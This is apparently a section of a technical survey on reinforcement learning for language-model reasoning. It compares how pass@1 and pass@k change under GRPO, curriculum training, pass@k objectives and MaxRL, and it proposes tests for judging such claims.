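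Their analysis of the agents suggests that training improved the use of existing abilities. On all five gained questions, the starting model's searches had found the linking fact, but the model failed to use it properly in the next search. The GRPO agent searched in much the same way but made better use of what it found. They describe the effect as a shift of probability among strategies the starting model already had. Such a shift can matter a great deal in practice, but it gives no reason to think that the starting model would never solve these questions.

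The SFT result qualifies the earlier contrast with distillation, because it shows that imitation can also reduce the number of problems a model solves. After training on expert examples, the agent solved three questions that the starting model could not, but failed on seven that the starting model could solve. The examples followed a fixed template, and the SFT agent used about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the starting model.

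### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a much larger gain. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that a model seldom or never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and they trained their model on the solutions with SFT. They then trained it with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include difficult ones while still producing some successes. They repeated the whole cycle three times.

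Pass@256, averaged over five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, rose by 9.8 points with this curriculum and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model's problems separately, and the curriculum versions solved 226 of them. The totals imply that the curriculum versions failed on 38 problems the starting models had solved. Such a large imbalance between gains and losses is hard to explain by resampling.

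Because a teacher wrote some of the training solutions, the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning alone made the problems solvable. It comes closer to showing that a few dozen outside examples followed by reinforcement learning can do more than reinforcement learning alone. Testing the SFT stage without the GRPO stage would help separate their effects.

Some of the baseline scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which a stronger reasoning model helped train, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. Cai and colleagues do not report the temperature or length limit for these tests. If the limit cut off many answers, some of the gain may come from learning to finish within it. Taşaltı and colleagues found that this can raise pass@k greatly. For one model, one table also lists 86 unsolved problems, while the scores in another imply about 53.

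Here too, more attempts might narrow the gap. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k rose from 10.0% at k = 64 to 26.7% at k = 256, while its curriculum version's rose from 31.1% to 45.6%. The starting model was still far behind, but its score was rising steeply, so it may need only a few hundred more samples to solve some of the remaining problems.

### Logic puzzles

Cheng and colleagues compared their Guru models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Both Guru models improved pass@k on Zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses a list of clues to work out which person, house or other item belongs in each position. Cheng and colleagues describe this improvement as expanding the starting model's reasoning boundary. On other tasks, the patterns were different and also varied with model size.

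They suggest that the difference comes from the starting model's pretraining data. Mathematics and code are common in that data, so reinforcement learning may mostly draw out existing skills. Synthetic logic puzzles are less common, which leaves more to learn. In a separate experiment, training on other subjects improved single-answer accuracy in mathematics, code and science, but meaningful gains in logic required training on logic problems. This is reasonable evidence that the logic training taught something specific to such puzzles, but it does not show that the starting model's p was zero.

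A lead on Zebra puzzles could in principle disappear at a larger k, as it could for the search agents. Lucky guesses are less of a concern when an answer has many parts that must all be right. Answer format is a more serious concern, because the checker for these tasks reads only answers in a required form.

### A table of individual problems

A table that sorts problems by which model solved them shows which problems changed, unlike a pass@k curve. The examples below count a problem as solved if at least one sampled answer was correct.

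| Comparison | Samples per problem | Gained | Lost | Kept | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 1,024 | 0 | 4 | 19 | 7 |
| Overtraining study, three benchmarks | 256 | 38 | 152 | 559 | 227 |
| Zhai and colleagues, linked searches | 64 | 5 | 1 | 76 | 18 |
| Zhai and colleagues, mathematics | 64 | 3 | 3 | 81 | 13 |
| Cai and colleagues, five models together | 256 | 226 | 38 | 2,224 | 312 |

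"Never solved" means that neither model solved the problem in the samples drawn. The first row comes from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its empty "gained" cell is the most direct support for the view that RLVR makes no new problems solvable, but the row covers only 30 problems. In a block of about 50 programming problems, Yue and colleagues found one gained and four lost.

The table also has a selection problem. Suppose p is 0.3% for both models. Each has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the problem has a 25% chance of appearing in the "gained" column and the same chance of appearing in the "lost" column, even though nothing changed. Using the same samples to prove improvement on the gained problems would be circular, because those problems were selected partly due to the starting model's bad luck.

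Fresh samples solve this:

1. Draw the same number of answers from both models, with settings chosen beforehand, and sort the problems into the four groups.
2. Draw a second set from the starting model and build the same table for the starting model against itself. This shows how many gains and losses to expect from chance.
3. For every problem in the gained and lost groups, draw a new and preferably larger set of answers from both models. Use only these to estimate how p changed.
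4. Read the correct answers to the gained problems, or run stronger tests on them, to remove guesses and faulty programs.
5. Repeat the comparison with other training runs if the claim is about a training method.

Drawing 1,000 new answers per problem makes the 0.3% example easy to recognize. Each model has a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once, so most of the apparent gains disappear. If training had raised p from 0.01% to 2%, the tuned model would solve the problem about 20 times on average, and the starting model would have only a 10% chance of solving it at all.

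With the new samples, we can also estimate how much p rose, which is more precise than calling the problem "newly solvable." If the starting model fails 10,000 times and the tuned model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, then p has risen from below about 0.03% to about 2%, and the expected number of attempts per success has dropped from more than 3,000 to 50. For someone who can run only a few hundred attempts, the problem has become solvable, even if the starting model would eventually have solved it.

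## Judging whether a gain at large k will improve the single answer

Most people ask a language model a question once and read one answer. The success rate of that answer, pass@1, can rise, fall or stay the same while pass@32 rises. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which the starting model solves with probabilities 0.8 and 0. The table shows three possible results of fine-tuning.

| Model | p, first problem | p, second problem | pass@1 | pass@32 |
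|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.8 | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| Tuned, single answers unchanged | 0.7 | 0.1 | 40% | 98% |
| Tuned, single answers worse | 0.6 | 0.1 | 35% | 98% |
| Tuned, single answers better | 0.8 | 0.1 | 45% | 98% |

All three tuned models solve the second problem in one attempt out of ten, which raises pass@32 by 48 points. The difference in pass@1 comes from the first problem, where a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 has no visible effect on pass@32.

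A gain at large k may still help someone who sees only one answer. A program might pick the right answer out of 32 samples, or further training might make the right answer more common, but whether either works has to be tested separately. The most direct evidence on how pass@1 and pass@k change together comes from models that researchers trained to raise pass@k itself.

### Training on pass@k

RLVR normally rewards each sampled answer on its own. To raise pass@k, a training method can instead reward a group of k answers if at least one of them is correct. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) did this in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* by drawing 16 answers per problem and averaging the reward over every possible group of k. In the version they used for language models, a correct answer earns credit only from groups in which all the other answers are wrong. With k = 8, if only one of the 16 answers is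 correct, it earns credit from every group it belongs to. If four are correct, each earns credit from 12% of its groups. This falls to 0.1% with eight correct answers and to zero with ten or more. A problem that the model already solves half of the time therefore has almost no effect on training.

Any method that optimizes pass@k exactly has this property, because it multiplies each problem's influence on training by the sensitivity factor from earlier, k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, this factor is 5.6 at p = 0.05, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 0.8.

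Each training step moves the model's weights slightly in the direction that raises the objective fastest, called the gradient. On a single problem, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 times the multiplier. The multiplier is never negative, so training on either objective moves the weights in the same direction, and only the size of the step differs.

Training on pass@1 and training on pass@k can favor different steps over a set of problems, because the problems share the model's weights and a step that helps with one can hurt another. Barakat and colleagues call this prompt interference. Suppose a model has p = 0.80 on an easy problem and 0.05 on a hard one, and a training step would raise the hard problem's p by 0.02 and lower the easy one's by 0.03. Average pass@1 would fall by half a percentage point. Pass@8 would rise from 34% to 44% on the hard problem and stay above 99.99%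 on the easy one. Training on pass@8 favors this step because it gives a small change in p about 55,000 times as much weight on the hard problem as on the easy one. Training on pass@1 weights both problems equally, so it avoids the step.

Barakat and colleagues turn this into a general condition. For each problem, they compute an agreement score, which is positive if a step that raises p on that problem also raises average pass@1. The average of these scores can't be negative when all problems count equally, but it can be when the multipliers weight them. If the weighted average is negative, a small step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. This happens only if some problems have negative scores and those problems are mostly hard. They prove that if every problem that interferes strongly is harder than all the rest, the pass@k and pass@1 gradients oppose each other for every k above some threshold.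 They note that this assumption may not always hold.

They looked for the conflict in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using problems from the MATH benchmark. For the larger model, they kept 464 problems with p above 0.85 and 86 with p below 0.10. Most of the easy problems had positive scores, and most of the hard ones had negative scores. The average score was positive when all problems counted equally and negative when the pass@k multipliers were applied. This shows that the conflict can arise in a real model, but the contrast is sharper than in an ordinary training set because they left out the problems between the two groups. They also computed the gradients only for the final hidden layer.

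Their training runs are better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 five times, each time on 2,000 problems, and tested it on 500 others with 32 answers per problem. Over 500 steps, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. They also tracked the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine started at +0.03, was negative by step 125, and ended at −0.25.

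The change in the cosine fits their explanation well. But these figures compare the trained models with the starting model, which had already been fine-tuned for mathematics. Further training on these problems might have caused some of the drop in pass@1, whatever the objective. Training matching models on pass@1 would show how much the choice of objective contributed.

### Cases where pass@1 held up

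Walder and Karkhanis compared models trained on pass@1 with models trained on pass@8. The table gives their results, averaged over three training runs. The code problems are from HumanEval, and ARC is the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract reasoning puzzles.

| Model and task | pass@1 after pass@1 training | pass@1 after pass@8 training | pass@16 after pass@1 training | pass@16 after pass@8 training |
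|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and code, training on pass@8 lowered pass@1 by between 1.5 and 4 points. On ARC, it raised pass@1 by about 25 points, because training on pass@1 had stalled with almost every puzzle unsolved.

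Some of the smaller differences may be unreliable. For Llama on code after pass@1 training, the reported pass@2 is 67.45%, 0.07 points above pass@1. Each extra attempt can add no more to pass@k than the one before, so 14 further attempts could add at most about one point, but the reported pass@16 is more than five points higher. The figures may come from separate sets of samples, in which case the noise is larger than the curve suggests.

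Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* that training on pass@k does not harm pass@1. They also trained the resulting model on pass@1 in a second phase. The table shows pass@1 for two Qwen2.5 models on logic and number puzzles, and for a ByteDance model on two benchmarks of questions about images.

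| Model | Before training | pass@1 training | pass@k training | pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, puzzles | 4.7% | 12.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, puzzles | 10.9% | 45.2% | 44.5% | 46.8% |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, images | 62.9% | 63.7% | 63.0% | 64.4% |

In all three cases, average pass@1 was at least as high after pass@k training as before it, although pass@1 on one of the image benchmarks, MathVision, fell from 54.6% to 53.9%. In two of the three cases, the pass@k models scored 0.7 points lower than models given pass@1 training. Walder and Karkhanis found a difference in the same direction for mathematics and code, but the gap here is small enough to be noise.

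### What differs between the studies

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Barakat and colleagues compare with the starting model, Walder and Karkhanis with a model trained on pass@1, and Chen, Qin and colleagues with both. A method can improve on the starting model and still give worse single answers than training on pass@1 does.

The methods also treat easy problems differently. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that Chen, Qin and colleagues' method, when it samples many answers per problem, maximizes (2/k) × arcsin(√pass@k) instead of pass@k. Both are highest when pass@k is 1, but the transformed objective's multiplier shrinks more slowly as problems get easier. The table compares the multipliers for a hard problem and an easy one with k = 8, leaving out the limits that practical methods put on the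 size of each update.

| Objective | Multiplier at p = 0.05 | Multiplier at p = 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Chen, Qin and colleagues' pass@8 | 1.5 | 0.008 | 185 |
| pass@8 itself | 5.6 | 0.0001 | 55,000 |

Only the ratio matters, because the learning rate can compensate for a difference in overall size. Both pass@8 methods strongly favor the hard problem, but one does so about 300 times more than the other. If hard problems interfere with easy ones, the milder method should do less damage to pass@1. Chen, Qin and colleagues also tried blending the two signals. Their blend reduces the pass@1 part as the model solves a problem more often, so it still plays down easy problems.

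The starting accuracy also matters. Barakat and colleagues' model began with a pass@1 of 70%, so there were many easy problems on which its accuracy could fall. The 7-billion-parameter model in Chen, Qin and colleagues' puzzle experiment began at 4.7%. Most of its problems had a p near zero, where the multipliers are similar. At k = 8, for example, the multiplier for p = 0.01 is only twice the one for p = 0.1. Training such a model on pass@8 is therefore much like training it on pass@1, and the model has little existing accuracy to lose.

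Two methods with the same objective can also produce different pass@k curves because one has a noisier training signal. The credit that Walder and Karkhanis give to an answer is never negative, so on average every sampled answer gets a small push upward, which adds noise. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a baseline so that the credits for each problem add up to zero. This cut the variance of the gradient by 77% on average on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

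These explanations fit the results, but the studies differ in all these ways at once, and also in their models and tasks. A good way to separate the explanations would be to run both the exact and the transformed objective on the same model, once with easy problems and once with hard ones.

### Problems with no correct samples

Yu explains that pass@k training can fail on problems a model almost never solves, even though the multiplier is largest there. As p approaches zero, the multiplier approaches k, but training has to estimate the gradient from sampled answers. If none of them is correct, the estimate is zero, and multiplying it by k changes nothing. As p approaches 1, the multiplier approaches zero, so training does little to make a fairly reliable answer more reliable. Yu concludes that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but may be unsuitable as a training objective.

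The argument about easy problems is a real objection for anyone who wants better single answers. The argument about hard problems applies equally to pass@1 training, where the model also learns nothing from a group of wrong answers. Yu also argues that pass@k provides no distinct training signal because its gradient points in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient. This is true for a single problem, but Barakat and colleagues show that the two gradients can point in different directions when averaged over many problems. Yu's paper is theoretical, and the ARC results show that pass@k training can help when the model occasionally finds a solution.

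In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. With enough ordinary training, the model produced some correct answers on about 6% of the problems. Training on pass@k did worse, and each increase in k lowered both the share of problems solved within eight attempts and the average reward for single answers.

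They attribute this to the group reward, which gives a wrong answer some credit when it shares a group with a correct one and so narrows the gap between right and wrong answers. Under the formulas behind Chen, Qin and colleagues' method, if one answer out of 32 is correct, GRPO multiplies the update for that answer by 5.6, while their pass@8 version multiplies it by 1.7, so a rare success has less influence on the model.

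Chen, Qin and colleagues also found that training slowed as k rose, but that a learning rate four times as high offset this. Some of the loss that Qu and colleagues measured may likewise come from smaller steps. A higher learning rate can't help with problems where no sample is correct. Showing the model the opening of a human-written solution during training did help, because the model then sometimes reached the right answer. After training on a mixture of problems with and without these openings, the model's pass@1 on competition mathematics rose from 48% to as much as 58%, and its pass@16 rose from 77% to 83%.

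### Favoring hard problems without dropping easy ones

A training method can favor hard problems and still keep improving the easy ones. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose MaxRL, the method that appeared earlier in the comparisons of solution diversity. Its target is the average of log p instead of the average of p. The logarithm can be written as a sum over failures,

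log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

and each (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Raising log p therefore means raising pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on. The multiplier for pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so dividing by k and adding up the terms gives

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

A problem with p = 0.05 gets a multiplier of 20, and one with p = 0.8 gets 1.25. A problem that the model always solves still gets a multiplier of 1, as in pass@1 training, whereas training on pass@8 alone would give it 0.

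No finite number of samples can estimate the whole sum, so MaxRL stops after T terms, which makes the multiplier [1 − (1 − p)^T]/p. This takes only a small change to the training code. MaxRL adds up the updates for the correct answers, as ordinary training does, but divides by the number of correct answers instead of the number sampled. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with N samples this gives the right result on average for T = N. Their final version also subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, which makes T equal to N − 1. With 16 samples, the multiplier is 10.7 at p = 0.05 and 1.25 at p = 0.8, a ratio of about 9, which is far below the ratios for the two pass@8 methods.

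They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was also higher than that of both the starting model and the GRPO model. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k.

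A longer experiment shows that the timing of the comparison matters. Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook GRPO at around 30 epochs and finished with a higher pass@1. Someone who stopped both runs after 10 epochs would have concluded that MaxRL gave worse single answers in exchange for a better pass@k.

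Pass@k can improve at large k without lowering pass@1. The gain also doesn't have to come from more varied solutions, as d'Aliberti and colleagues showed with MaxRL.

### Choosing one answer from many

A model can generate 32 answers and give the user only one. If an exact checker selects that answer, the user gets the full benefit of a gain in pass@32, but this requires generating 32 answers to each question. A checker that compares answers with a list of known results doesn't work on new questions.

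Without a checker, a common method is majority vote, which returns the most frequent final answer. With enough samples, this is the model's most likely answer. In the opening example, the starting model gets the first problem right by majority vote and the second one wrong. After fine-tuning, the right answer to the second problem has a probability of 0.1, but if one wrong answer has a probability of 0.5, the vote still returns that wrong answer. Pass@32 rises from 50% to 98%, while the success rate of majority vote stays at about 50%.

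The result of a majority vote also depends on how the model's mistakes are spread. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10% and the other 90% is divided equally among 90 wrong answers. Out of 300 samples, the right answer gets about 30 votes and wins easily, because each wrong answer gets only about 3. More varied mistakes can therefore improve the majority vote while leaving pass@k unchanged. But variety can also make the vote worse if it lowers the probability of the right answer. If that probability drops from 45% to 35% while one wrong answer stays at 40%, the vote switches from right to wrong, although pass@32 remains above 99.99%.

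Another option is a learned scorer, a second model that estimates whether each answer is correct. Its mistakes can cancel much of a gain at large k. Suppose p is 0.1 and the scorer accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, it accepts about 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so a random choice among the accepted answers is right a third of the time. Drawing 1,000 samples adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the success rate stays at a third while pass@k approaches 100%. If the system instead returns the highest-scoring answer, drawing more samples makes it more likely that some wrong answer gets a very high score.

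In 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues, majority voting and learned scorers stopped improving much after a few hundred samples, while coverage kept rising. Those models and scorers are long out of date, so the point where selection levels off now has to be measured again for each system.

Dang and colleagues show that a model with better pass@k can also do better after selection. They compared the last checkpoint of a small model's supervised fine-tuning with the averaged-weights version described earlier. On MATH500, the averaged version did 5 to 7% better when they chose one answer by majority vote or with a publicly available scorer. Its higher pass@1 probably explains part of this lead. But the lead grew as they drew more samples, which suggests that the model's better results at large k also contributed.

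### Training the model again

Further reinforcement learning may turn occasional correct answers into frequent ones. *Don't Repeat Yourself* uses this argument to defend a method that lowers pass@1. There is good reason to expect the further training to work in some cases, because if p rises from zero to 0.1, the chance that a group of eight answers contains a correct one rises from zero to 57%.

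The size of the group determines which gains are useful. Increasing p from 0.001 to 0.005 raises pass@256 from 23% to 72%, but the chance of a correct answer in a group of 16 only from 1.6% to 7.7%. The gain also has to apply to the problems used in the next round of training, and a higher pass@k on a test set is only indirect evidence of that.

Dang and colleagues used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to continue training from three checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning: the last one, an early one with a higher pass@4, and the averaged model. The averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either of the others, but it had an advantage because it started with a high pass@1 as well as a high pass@k. The early checkpoint is more informative because it started with a lower pass@1 than the last checkpoint, yet improved more. That supports the idea that a better pass@k helps later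 training, though early and late checkpoints also differ in other ways, such as how closely they fit the training examples.

Chen, Qin and colleagues' second phase is a more direct test. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 30.8% on the puzzles after training on pass@k and then on pass@1, compared with 12.9% after pass@1 training alone. Much of the improvement came from a few kinds of puzzle. On cryptography puzzles, pass@1 was 1.2% after pass@1 training alone, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after the second phase. On sequence puzzles, the second phase lowered pass@1 from 14.1% to 10.6%.

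The 32-billion-parameter model gained much less from the extra phase, with a final pass@1 of 46.8% instead of 45.2%. It had already reached 95.8% on the cryptography puzzles with pass@1 training alone. This suggests that pass@k training is most useful when ordinary training gets stuck on problems that the model could learn to solve. The second phase may also have increased the total amount of training. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that pass@1 training stopped producing gains after a while, which makes extra steps a less likely explanation, but the proper comparison would be a pass@1 run of the same total length.

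Walder and Karkhanis trained a model on pass@8 for the first 1,500 steps and on pass@1 after that. Pass@1 rose faster after the switch. Compared with a model trained only on pass@1, the final model scored higher at every larger k they tested but the same at k = 1, so in this case starting with pass@8 didn't improve the single answer.

### Tests to run before claiming a benefit

The right test depends on how the user is supposed to get a better answer. An evaluator who already has the samples for a pass@k curve can do the first two of these at almost no cost:

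- **Compare pass@1 directly.** Report the difference between the two models with a paired interval, since a "flat" pass@1 could hide a real loss. Also check whether p fell on the problems that the starting model usually solved, using separate samples to sort the problems and to measure the change.
- **Take a majority vote.** Use the stored answers of both models, with the number of samples that the finished system would draw. Count unreadable answers in the same way for both.
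- **Run the actual scorer.** Test it at several values of k, because a scorer that works well on 8 samples may add nothing on 256. Plot its success rate beside pass@k to see how much of the gain it recovers.
- **Include the cost.** Compare the fine-tuned model and its selection method with the starting model given the same amount of computation, including the cost of running the scorer.

A claim about later training has to be tested with a training run. The evaluator should train both models further on the same problems, with the same number of steps and group size, and tune the learning rate separately for each. Several random seeds are necessary because the difference in final pass@1 may be only a point or two. Measuring pass@k on the training problems beforehand, with k equal to the group size, is also useful because it shows how often each model will have a correct answer to learn from.

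If the first phase of fine-tuning trained on pass@k, the comparison should include a model trained on pass@1 throughout, because an improvement in the second phase might only recover what was lost in the first. Both runs should continue until pass@1 stops rising, since the GSM8K experiment with MaxRL shows that the ranking of two methods can reverse after 20 more epochs.
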